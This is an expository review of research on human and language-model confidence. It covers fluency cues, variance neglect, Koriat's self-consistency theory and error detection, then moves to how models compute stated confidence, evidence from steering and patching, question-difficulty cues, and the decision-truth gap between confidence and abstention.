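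Rhodes and Castel suspected that words in large print seemed more memorable because they were easier to read. To test this, they showed 20 students some words in ordinary lower case and others in alternating capitals, such as "PiAnO". Large print made the ordinary words seem more memorable, but not those in alternating capitals, which were hard to read at either size. This supports the idea that people rely on ease of reading, at least when judging memory. Ackerman noted in a review that a harder-to-read font did not change people's judgments in reasoning tasks.

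In a perceptual experiment by Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau (2015), participants saw two overlaid striped patterns, one tilted left and the other right. They decided which had the higher contrast and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 4. *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* describes how the researchers kept accuracy about equal in two conditions. The weaker pattern had 35% of the stronger one's contrast in one condition and 70% in the other. The second would normally be harder, so the researchers raised the stronger pattern's contrast in it to compensate. Both patterns therefore had more contrast in the 70% condition, and people were more confident there.

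*Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness* (Samaha and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar effect in 15 people. Participants were more confident when the evidence was stronger overall, but their ability to tell the patterns apart did not reliably differ. The researchers could easily have missed a real difference in a group this small, so they also ran a Bayesian test, which favoured no difference by nine to one. Participants answered slightly faster when the evidence was stronger (877 milliseconds on average, compared with 908), so speed may have contributed to their confidence. According to Rahnev, response times follow confidence in some dissociations and accuracy in others.

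### Why confidence can change on its own

Researchers disagree about why people become more confident when the evidence for both options is stronger. The best-known explanation is that people consider only the evidence for the option they chose, which researchers call positive evidence. Rahnev simulated a task in which a person has to say which of two circles contains more dots. One circle had 100 dots, and the other had 80 in the easy version and 99 in the hard one. With noisy impressions of the number of dots, accuracy was 83% on the easy task and 52% on the hard one. He then assumed that people are highly confident whenever the chosen circle seems to have more than 110 dots. This produced high confidence on 27% of the easy trials and 43% of the hard ones, whereas real people are more confident on the easy task. A rule based on the difference between the circles produced high confidence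 on 64% of the easy trials and 48% of the hard ones, which matches the direction seen in people.

The positive evidence account also did badly when Shekhar and Rahnev compared 13 models of confidence, ranking 12th and 11th in two experiments. It ranked 2nd in another experiment, where people became more confident in both right and wrong answers as the task got easier.

Rahnev favours variance neglect, an explanation he and his colleagues first proposed in 2011. In this account, some conditions make a person's internal evidence more variable, and the person doesn't fully allow for it. Suppose the evidence in one condition averages 1 in favour of the right option, with a standard deviation of 1, and a person feels sure whenever the evidence for either option exceeds 2. They are right 84% of the time and sure 16% of the time. If another condition doubles both the average and the standard deviation,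 they are still right 84% of the time, but with the same threshold they are now sure 52% of the time.

This is hard to test directly because researchers can't observe the evidence inside a person's head, so Shekhar and Rahnev tested artificial neural networks, whose internal evidence they could measure. The networks showed the same dissociations as people in all three tasks, and stronger stimuli did produce more variable evidence. This shows that variance neglect is enough to produce the dissociations, but people's dissociations may have a different cause.

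Variance neglect is unlikely to explain every dissociation. Some people seem to use additional cues, such as font size or the physical effort of giving a response. They may also fail to ignore irrelevant information. In one experiment, people judging the brightness of moving dots became less confident when the dots moved in a wider range of directions, although their judgments were just as accurate.

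Under variance neglect, the same evidence produces both the choice and the confidence, and people only misjudge how reliable that evidence is. A dissociation between confidence and accuracy therefore doesn't show that people evaluate their choices with a separate process.

### Agreement among considerations

In Koriat's self-consistency theory, people's choices and their confidence also come from the same considerations. *Confidence judgments* (Koriat, 2019) explains that people choosing between two answers bring to mind a small number of considerations, one at a time, and pick the answer that most of them support. The more consistently the considerations support that answer, the more confident people are. Someone asked whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra might think of Sydney's size, its fame and how often it appears in the news. All of these favour Sydney, so the person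 confidently gives the wrong answer.

People with similar backgrounds draw on much the same considerations. Suppose that 70% of the considerations people might think of favour answer A, and each person thinks of five at random. About 84% of people will then choose A, with an average of 77% of their considerations supporting it. The other 16% will choose B, with an average of 64% of their considerations supporting it. People who choose the popular answer should therefore be more confident, whether or not it is right.

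The theory predicts that when most people get a question right, those who answer correctly will be more confident than those who don't, and that when most people get it wrong, the relation will reverse. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, brought together 16 experiments, most of them already published, and found this reversal in all of them. In one, people matched foreign words to their English meanings. Others involved general knowledge, the lengths of lines, memory for sentences and predictions of other people's preferences. A question such as whether Toronto or Venice is further north misleads many people because Canada seems colder than Italy.

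In another experiment, Koriat gave 120 students 62 questions that most people got right and 62 that most got wrong, with majorities of roughly equal size. Students were right 69% of the time on the first set and 31% on the second, but their average confidence was 70% on both. Their confidence had an AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones of 0.60 on the first set and 0.43, which is worse than chance, on the second. The AUROC across both sets was 0.52, but it rose to 0.59 when Koriat scored the majority's answer as correct.

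These results explain why confidence is usually useful. People learn from the world they live in, so most of the considerations that occur to them favour the truth, and the popular answer is usually right. Confidence that follows agreement will therefore look like confidence that follows accuracy unless the questions are unusual. People can't compare a belief directly with the world, so they judge it by how well it fits with their other beliefs. Several considerations may agree because they all rest on the same mistake, and a person who counts them as independent support will be too confident.

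The experiments provide stronger evidence that confidence follows the popular answer than that people sample considerations in the way Koriat describes. With two options, the reversal must occur if people are more confident in popular answers, whatever the reason. Koriat discusses two rival theories that also predict it. In one, people trust memories that seem vivid or complete, as many false memories do. In the other, people are confident when a test item closely resembles what they have stored in memory, as some items they never studied do. An AUROC of 0.59 also leaves a lot unexplained. Some people know the answer, such as one participant who correctly chose Canberra because he had lived there most of his life.

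The same pattern may extend beyond questions of fact. Bajšanski and colleagues found the reversal in syllogistic reasoning, according to Koriat's 2019 paper. In perception, *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency* (2021) reports that observers' confidence followed their own biased accounts of what they saw rather than the stimulus.

### How people can notice an error they have just made

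In Koriat's theory, most of the considerations always support the chosen answer, so a person can be unsure of it but can't think, at the moment of choosing, that the other answer is more likely. The students in Koriat's experiment couldn't have reported such a thought, because the confidence scale started at 50%. But people sometimes know at once that they have made a mistake, for example when they press the wrong key.

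Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, explain what a model needs to account for this. They describe a person judging whether a stimulus is moving left or right. The true direction, d, is −1 for left and 1 for right. The person receives noisy evidence, X, whose average is d, and answers "right" if X is above zero and "left" otherwise.

In a first-order model, confidence depends on the same X as the choice. Suppose the two directions are equally likely and the noise has a standard deviation of 1:

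1. The stimulus moves left, but because of noise X comes out at 0.3.
2. X is above zero, so the person answers "right".
3. The probability that this answer is correct, given X, is 1 / (1 + e^(−2X)), or about 0.65.
4. The person is wrong but 65% confident.

If X had favoured "left", the person would have answered "left". Confidence in the chosen answer can therefore never fall below 0.5 in this model, and the person can't detect the error without new evidence.

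In a second-order model, the choice depends on one sample of evidence and confidence on another, though the two are usually correlated. The samples might come from separate pathways in the brain, or one might be a noisy copy of the other. Fleming and Daw compare this to judging someone else's answer. An observer who has their own view of the stimulus can see what the other person answered, but can't see the evidence behind it. In the simplest case, where the noise in the two samples is independent, an error might go as follows:

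1. The stimulus moves left. The sample for the choice is 0.3, so the person answers "right".
2. The sample for confidence is −1.5. On its own, this makes the odds of right to left only about 0.05 to 1.
3. The person's own answer is also evidence. If they know that they choose correctly 84% of the time, having answered "right" multiplies the odds by 0.84/0.16, or about 5.3.
4. The odds that the answer is correct are now about 0.26 to 1, a probability of 21%. The person can conclude that they have probably made an error.

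The more strongly the samples are correlated, the less often they disagree. If they are identical, the second-order model becomes a first-order one, and the person can no longer detect the error.

Another possible explanation, besides a second-order process, is what Fleming and Daw call a postdecisional model, in which evidence keeps arriving after the choice and adds to what the person already had. If a sample of −1.1 follows the original 0.3, the total is −0.8 and confidence falls to about 17%. Moran, Teodorescu and Usher (2015), in *Post choice information integration as a causal determinant of confidence*, found that people use such evidence. In three experiments, changing what people could see after they made a choice affected how well their confidence separated right choices from wrong ones.

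Fleming and Daw give two reasons to think that a postdecisional model is not enough. First, people sometimes signal an error so quickly that they may already have had evidence against their choice when they made it. Second, in a second-order model, a person's own answer informs their confidence. In a study by Siedlecka and colleagues, people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better when they reported it after deciding than when they reported it before. The second-order model predicts this, but people who decided first may also have had more time to think.

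### The feeling of error

The best evidence for a feeling of error comes from simple laboratory tasks done under time pressure. People often notice their mistakes without feedback, and may correct them. Around the time of a wrong response, scalp electrodes also pick up a signal called the error-related negativity, which comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. The signal shows that the brain registers something about the error very early, but it doesn't by itself show that the person feels anything.

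It is unclear whether this feeling differs in kind from a weak feeling of rightness. Fleming and Daw's framework places both on a single scale from certainty of being wrong to certainty of being right. Someone guessing between two options is near the middle, while someone who meant to press the left-hand key but pressed the right-hand one is close to certain of being wrong. Boldt and Yeung found some support for a single scale when they recorded brain activity during a visual task. The patterns that indicated errors also predicted how confident people were in their correct choices. Yeung and Summerfield (2012) likewise argue in *Metacognition in human decision-making* that confidence and error monitoring follow common principles.

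But the two feelings might depend on different comparisons. A person who presses the wrong key can compare that action with what they meant to do, and may have no doubt about the right answer. A person with a weak feeling of rightness may have done exactly what they intended but be unsure whether it was correct. Most research on error monitoring has studied slips under time pressure, whereas research on confidence has mostly used stimuli that are hard to see, so any difference between the feelings could come from the tasks. The brain patterns that Boldt and Yeung found don't settle whether the feelings are the same, since the same activity could contribute to two different feelings.

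The question is harder for reasoning than for the simple, discrete decisions on which, as Yeung and Summerfield point out, both fields have concentrated. In a choice between two options, confidence below 50% means the other option is more likely. But a person who picks one of ten options at random should have 10% confidence in it, and has no reason to think any other option is better. In a long calculation, someone may also sense that a step went wrong without knowing what the answer should be. If the feeling of error is only the low end of the feeling of rightness, people who report an error in a step should also lose confidence in their answer. If they sometimes remain confident, the two feelings must be at least partly separate.

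## How a language model computes confidence in its answer

Researchers can record and change the activations of a language model whose weights are public. This lets them test whether the model's confidence comes directly from the process that chose the answer or from a separate evaluation. First-order and second-order theories of human confidence differ on the same question. The result may depend on which of the three common measures of confidence researchers use, because these often give different results.

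### Three measures of confidence

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in an answer by its log-probability, by agreement across repeated answers, or by the confidence the model states. Longer answers have lower probabilities overall, so researchers often average the log-probability over the tokens. For an answer with token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the average log-probability is −0.16, which corresponds to about 0.85 per token. This figure measures how strongly the model favoured those particular words, so it can be low for a right answer that the model could have phrased in many ways.

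To measure agreement, researchers have the model answer the same question several times with some randomness. If seven of ten answers are "Canberra", two are "Sydney" and one is "Melbourne", the agreement on Canberra is 0.7. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same thing and adds up −p ln p over the groups, where p is each group's share. In this example the entropy is 0.80; it would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.3 if all ten differed.

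The three measures draw on different information.

| Measure | Information it can draw on | What researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | The model's probabilities for the words of one answer | Access to token probabilities, which many companies don't provide |
| Agreement | The spread of answers over repeated attempts | Several answers, and a way to tell whether two of them match |
| Stated confidence | Potentially all the text so far, including any reasoning trace, and the activations computed from it | Only the ability to ask |

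Agreement between a model's separate attempts at a question resembles the process in Koriat's self-consistency theory and has the same weakness, which is that it can be high when the answer is wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined claims in biographies and found agreement a poor substitute for stated confidence because separate attempts often repeated the same error.

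Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Comes from Experience* that all three measures also leave out the model's track record. They kept a record of each model's past answers and whether these were right. For each new answer, they found the 50 past cases most similar in task and stated confidence, and calculated how often the model had been right in them. They then showed the model some of its record, asked it to restate its confidence, and averaged the restated confidence with the calculated rate. In 23 of 24 comparisons, this average separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as agreement across ten samples did.

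Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's stated confidence is consistent across different ways of asking for it. They asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero. If the three formats measured the same thing, they should have ranked the questions in a similar order, but the rank correlations between them were only 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but passed on 26.8% of those questions. Under these rules, answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model that really was 90% confident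 should never have passed.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared the measures using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It can be split into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures calibration error. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each level of confidence differs from overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. On 842 questions, agreement had a higher resolution than stated confidence (0.064 against 0.032), but stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (0.037 against 0.070). After the researchers converted the labels to probabilities, stated confidence mostly stayed near the models' overall accuracy of 28%, which kept its calibration error low but made it less useful for telling right answers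 from wrong ones.

These models are small and far behind the best current ones, but size alone may not solve the problem. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), the link between stated and log-probability confidence tends to strengthen with size in base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, but levels off or weakens in instruction-tuned models. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that got 16% to 29% of ten-option questions right stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above their token probabilities.

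### Before and after reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, the timing of the question matters too. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish two probabilities:

- Before reasoning: P(right | question)
- After reasoning: P(right | question, trace, answer)

Before a model starts a problem, its confidence should be the chance that it will solve the problem on a typical attempt. Once it has finished, its confidence should be the chance that this particular attempt succeeded. Both can be correct and still differ, but the second, averaged over all the attempts the model might make, should equal the first. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem go smoothly and are right 90% of the time, while the other half run into trouble and are right 35% of the time. Its confidence should be 62.5% before it starts, and either 90% or 35% once it has finished.

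Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence before and after reasoning. During training, a model made several attempts at each maths problem. The target for its confidence before reasoning was the share of attempts that were right, so if five of eight were right, the target was 0.625 for all eight. The target for its confidence after reasoning was 1 if that attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong. The reward for each estimate was 1 − (confidence − target)².

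The 7-billion-parameter model's confidence after reasoning had an AUROC of 0.81 and an expected calibration error of 0.028 on new maths problems. The best model trained to give only one estimate had a calibration error of 0.059. A model trained to state its confidence only before reasoning had an AUROC of 0.68 at the smaller size and 0.51 at the larger, where it gave almost every problem the same confidence. To check that the targets mattered, the researchers also trained models with the two targets swapped. Swapping made calibration worse at both sizes on three sets of questions unlike the training problems. On the maths problems, it made the larger model worse but the smaller one slightly better.

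Reasoning moved confidence slightly in the right direction. On the unfamiliar questions, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

The second probability takes the trace into account, but it is still result confidence and not a process judgment, because the training target depends only on the answer. If a kind of flawed reasoning leads to the right answer 40% of the time, the model earns the most reward by stating 40% after such reasoning. Recognising the flaw earns reward only where it helps predict whether the answer is right.

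A model's confidence, and how it changes, also depends on how the model fails. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured models' confidence before and after they answered. When models hallucinated (made something up), their confidence stayed high. It was lowest and least stable when their reasoning failed. When they lacked the knowledge to answer, they often began uncertain and became less confident after answering. Attempting to reason may therefore give a model evidence of a problem that inventing a fact does not.

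### When a model forms its confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked when a model computes the confidence it states. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes it only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, the model computes it as the answer ends, stores it and looks it up later.

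The main experiments tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, on trivia questions. The model first answered each question. The researchers then showed it the question and its own answer, followed by a new line and a request to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, and the model then gave its rating.

The two hypotheses make different predictions about the newline token after the answer. A language model of this kind computes each position using only the text up to that point, so its computation at the newline can't use the request for a rating, which comes later. If changes at the newline alter the rating in a way that depends on confidence, the model must have computed something about its confidence before the request.

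The researchers first tried steering the model's confidence rating. They averaged the activations separately for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance", and used the difference between the two averages as a direction for confidence. All 50 answers were correct. Adding this direction at the newline raised the model's rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also worked, but mainly in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token straight after the newline had no effect.

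The researchers next used activation patching. They replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which reduced the model's confidence to the lowest level, and then restored the original activations at a single position. At layer 25, restoring the newline recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the colon recovered almost all of it, but only in later layers, as expected, because the model produces its rating directly from the colon's final activations.

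To rule out that the newline carried only a copy of the answer, the researchers swapped newline activations between questions. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had less effect. The text of the questions and answers stayed the same, so the newline must have carried information specific to confidence.

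Finally, the researchers traced the route by blocking attention between particular positions. For this they used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9:

- When they stopped the colon from attending to the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control condition.
- When they stopped the colon from attending to the newline, about 21% changed, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36.
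- When they stopped the newline from attending to the answer, about 20% changed, with the largest effect in layers 22 to 28.

The newline therefore seems to gather information from the answer, and the colon later retrieves it. With the longer prompt, cutting the direct link between the newline and the colon had no effect. More than a hundred tokens lay between them, so the information could probably travel through those instead. But when the researchers stopped every later token from attending to the newline, 20% of ratings changed.

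This is strong evidence against the just-in-time hypothesis, at least as the main mechanism, but weaker evidence that models evaluate their answers in ordinary use. The prompt began by telling the model that it would see an answer it had given before, which hinted that an evaluation might follow. The researchers also note that they did not test small changes in wording.

### Fluency or evaluation

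People tend to be more confident in answers that come to mind quickly. The closest equivalent in a model is an answer whose words were highly probable. If a model's stated confidence only reflects how probable those words were, their log-probabilities should explain most of it.

Kumaran and colleagues found that six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in the model's stated confidence. The summaries were the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Activations at the newline explained a further 38%. The researchers also steered, patched and averaged out the activations at the colon just before the answer, where the model produces the probabilities for the answer's first token. None of these interventions affected stated confidence.

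They conclude from this that stated confidence reflects a richer, second-order evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Their results rule out a simple readout of the six summaries, but are weaker evidence that stated confidence reflects such an evaluation.

The comparison is uneven because a probe on the newline can use thousands of numbers, while the rival first-order account uses six. Those six describe only the answer the model gave and leave out how probable the alternatives were, which a first-order account could easily include. The lack of an effect just before the answer is also limited evidence. Most answers were a few tokens long, and the model computes the probabilities for each later token at the token before it. Information from the process of choosing the words could therefore reach the newline through the answer itself.

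A second-order evaluation should also help catch errors. But in this experiment, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than average log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75. The extra 38% is variance in stated confidence, and some of it may be unrelated to whether the answer is right. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified a compact circuit that inflates stated confidence when models are wrong, and improved calibration by intervening on it. Such a circuit would also make stated confidence differ from log-probabilities, but by adding a bias. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests another interpretation, that stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to stand by an answer.

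The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that the model computes confidence separately from log-probabilities than that it computes confidence well. A better test of whether the model evaluates its answers would be to check whether the part of the newline signal that log-probabilities can't explain still predicts which answers are wrong.

### Adding a reasoning trace

In the main experiments, Gemma answered without writing out any reasoning, so its confidence couldn't have depended on written reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues repeated several of these experiments with Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. They again used trivia questions, and showed the model its full reasoning and answer before asking it to rate its confidence.

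Patching gave a similar result. After the researchers disrupted the question, trace and answer, restoring the newline's activations recovered much of the model's confidence, while restoring the next token's did not. Swapping newline activations also shifted ratings, mostly upwards. But replacing the newline's activations with an average had no effect on Magistral's ratings, although it had disrupted Gemma's.

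Linear probes suggested that information about the eventual rating increased over the course of the trace and was about as strong at the trace's last token as at the newline. So when the newline was disrupted, the model could probably use the information in the trace instead.

A trace about trivia often ends by stating the answer. One of Magistral's, about the name for a hare's nest, ended by saying that the name is "form". A probe at that point may be detecting an evaluation of the answer rather than of the steps, so this is not clear evidence that a model judges its reasoning as it goes. The researchers did not insert a flawed step to see whether confidence fell, and few trivia questions need a chain of reasoning that could go wrong in the middle.

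### Perceptual decisions and human-like biases

Log-probability confidence may be more than a rough guide to accuracy. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether this confidence behaves like that of an ideal observer, who bases both choice and confidence on the same noisy evidence. In three simple tasks, models that can process images judged which of two patches had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was angular or round.

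The measure of confidence was the difference between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the two options. If the difference is D, the probability of the favoured option, counting only these two, is 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), so a difference of 2 corresponds to 88%.

As a task gets easier, an ideal observer should become more confident in its right answers and less confident in its wrong ones. Suppose the evidence favours the right option by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The average strength of the evidence, ignoring direction, is then 1.01 when the observer is right and 0.64 when it is wrong. If the evidence favours the right option by 2 on average, these figures become 2.06 and 0.37. Noise seldom outweighs evidence this strong, and when it does, the result is usually only just on the wrong side of zero.

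Qwen 2.5 7B showed this pattern in all three tasks. Two versions of Gemma and the reasoning model Gemini Flash 3 mostly did too, although in one case confidence on wrong answers stayed flat. The pattern also appeared when Qwen judged which of two cities had more people. That task relies on memory, and Qwen was right only 62% of the time. The pattern did not appear in a harder task, in which models answered questions about blurred scenes of several objects. The researchers don't count this as a failure, because nobody knows how an ideal observer's evidence should change with blur.

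The models had biases in their choices. When two circles were the same size, Qwen chose the lower one only about 12.5% of the time. But a bias towards an answer is different from the dissociations between confidence and accuracy found in people. In the best-known of these, people become more confident when the evidence for both options is stronger. The researchers never strengthened both at once, so the study could not have revealed this effect in models. In the contrast task, the two patches always had an average contrast of 0.28, so any increase in one came with an equal decrease in the other. The researchers also varied the strength of the evidence and its reliability together, so they could not tell whether models neglect variance, as Rahnev suggests people do.

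There is better evidence for a different human-like bias. People often become more confident in an option because they chose it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's but as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's. An evaluation of how well an answer fits a question shouldn't depend on who gave the answer, so this bias also counts against the view that stated confidence is purely such an evaluation.

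### Question difficulty as a cue

A model could also estimate its confidence from the question alone. If it has learned that questions about obscure people are hard, it can state low confidence without checking whether it can recall the fact asked for. Other models trained on similar text might use the same cue. This heuristic would often work, since the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

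Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether a model can predict its own success better than another model can. They trained Llama3-70B to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly, and trained Qwen2.5-72B to make the same predictions about Llama. The two scored 77.6% and 78.2%. This is weak evidence by itself, because Llama was right on about 78% of the questions, so always predicting "right" would have scored about as well. A predictor trained on the records of eight models provided stronger evidence. Its average AUROC was 0.041 higher than that of predictors trained only on the records of the model being predicted. Much of what makes a model succeed or fail therefore seems to be common to many models.

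Simple features of a question can predict fairly well how reliably a model will answer it. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes on activations to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. For factual questions, probes on early layers often worked, but in 9 of 11 cases a classifier that used only the words of the question did as well or better. Probes on deeper layers beat the word-based classifier in most cases, so the activations held information that the classifier did not get from the words. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) likewise found that, after controlling for cues in the question, the model's own contribution to the prediction was much smaller than earlier work had reported.

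A subject's fame appears to be one such cue. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models typically rated their confidence at 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Claude's ratings followed its knowledge of the specific fact as closely as they followed fame, while those of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama followed fame more closely. Among obscure subjects, models were still slightly more confident about facts they knew, but knowing the fact explained only about 2% of the variance in confidence.

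In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations contain information about its own correctness that another model's activations lack. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a probe could do well by predicting whether the other model would be right. They therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions, but none for maths questions at any depth in the network.

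Research thus supports the view that models' confidence rests largely, but not entirely, on a shared difficulty heuristic. A model also has some information of its own about whether it can recall a fact. The probes showed no such advantage in maths, but they read the activations before the model had begun to reason, so they could capture only P(right | question). Whether a calculation will go wrong may not be determined at that point.

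Estimating a question's difficulty does not help a model judge whether a solution's reasoning is sound. The difficulty is the same for a sound and a flawed solution to the same problem, so any signal that separates them must come from the solutions themselves.

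## Stated confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

When a model states 80% confidence, the figure might estimate the chance that its answer is right or indicate how ready the model is to stand by it. Experiments in which a model can decline to answer help to distinguish the two.

### Confidence affects whether a model abstains

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions twice. The first time, the models had to pick one of four answers, and the researchers recorded their log-probability confidence. The second time, the models could also choose "5" to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its confidence from the first round predicted its abstentions much better than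 question difficulty did.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B's activations. The steering direction was the difference between its activations on 25 questions where it strongly favoured its answer over abstaining and on 25 where it barely did. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. At the strongest settings, steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

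The researchers attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers. This figure is hard to interpret because Gemma always chose the most probable option, including "5", the option to abstain. A shift in probability away from "5" is therefore almost the same as a decision not to abstain. The direction may have captured willingness to answer as well as confidence in the answer, since the researchers built it from the margin between the real answers and abstaining.

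In another test, models were told in the prompt to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it also abstained when its confidence was above the threshold. At 80% confidence, it abstained half the time when the threshold was about 46%.

The researchers also collected stated confidence. It separated right answers from wrong ones less well than log-probability confidence did, but it improved predictions of abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for log-probability confidence. Stated confidence may therefore measure something besides whether an answer is likely to be right.

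### The decision-truth gap

Kumaran investigated this in an experiment that separates the choice of an answer from the decision to stand by it:

1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate prompt, it sees the question and its answer and rates its confidence, either with one of ten labels or with a number from 0 to 100. The prompt doesn't mention abstaining.
3. In a third prompt, it sees the question and its answer again. It can commit, which means that a fictitious user sees the answer, or abstain, in which case the user sees "I don't know".

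Reasoning models also saw their reasoning trace in the second and third prompts. The design resembles experiments in which a rat chooses left or right according to a smell, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. Neuroscientists use the rat's willingness to wait as a measure of its confidence. Researchers can ask a model for its confidence directly and check what the stated confidence predicts.

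Kumaran defined the decision-truth gap as

decision-truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The AUROC for abstention is the probability that a random answer the model stands by had higher confidence than a random one it withholds. A positive gap (abstention AUROC minus correctness AUROC) means confidence predicts whether the model stands by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The table shows both AUROCs for four models that answered factual questions without reasoning and rated their confidence with labels.

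| Model | Stated confidence: abstention | Stated confidence: correctness | Log-probability: abstention | Log-probability: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Kumaran tested eight models, counting Qwen 3 235B twice because it ran both with and without reasoning. The average gap for stated confidence was +0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, and it was about as large in reasoning models as in the others. For log-probability confidence, the average gap over 23 combinations was indistinguishable from zero, although Gemma 3 and GPT-4o had clear positive gaps on the factual questions.

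The gap alone proves little, because even a perfectly calibrated model can produce one. Suppose such a model is 60% confident in half its answers and 80% confident in the other half, and abstains whenever its confidence is below 70%. Its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.62, a gap of 0.38, because many of the 60% answers are right and some of the 80% answers are wrong.

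The near-zero gap for log-probability confidence is more informative, because this measure would also have a large gap if models abstained whenever it fell below some threshold.

### Removing log-probability confidence

Kumaran tested whether stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, or also contains a separate component that is unrelated to correctness but affects whether the model commits to an answer. Kumaran used log-probability confidence as a stand-in for the evidence behind an answer because it was the best predictor of correctness in models that answered without reasoning.

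For each model and question set, Kumaran fitted a straight line:

stated confidence = α + β × log-probability confidence + residual

The residual is the part of stated confidence that log-probability confidence can't explain. Suppose two answers both have a log-probability confidence of 70%, for which the line predicts a stated confidence of 75%. If the model states 95% for one and 55% for the other, the residuals are +20 and −20 percentage points. Kumaran reasoned that if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual should predict nothing. If stated confidence also has a separate component, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness.

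The residual, which is stated confidence with log-probability confidence removed, predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64 across eight combinations of model and question set, but predicted correctness at about chance (median 0.49). In four of the eight, the AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, so answers with higher residuals tended to be wrong more often. Kumaran also removed stated confidence from log-probability confidence, and what remained predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). In these models, log-probability confidence therefore contains information about correctness that stated confidence lacks, but there is little sign of the opposite.

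This is good evidence that part of stated confidence predicts the model's decision but not whether the answer is correct. It is weaker evidence that this part is readiness to commit, because a persistent mistake about correctness would produce the same pattern. For example, if a model overrates every answer that names a famous person, it will state high confidence in those answers and also stand by them. The overrating will appear in the residual and predict abstention but not correctness, even though both the rating and the decision come from an estimate of correctness. Kumaran's prediction that noise would predict neither outcome assumes that the rating and the decision don't share errors. They may well share them, because the model makes both after reading the same question and answer.

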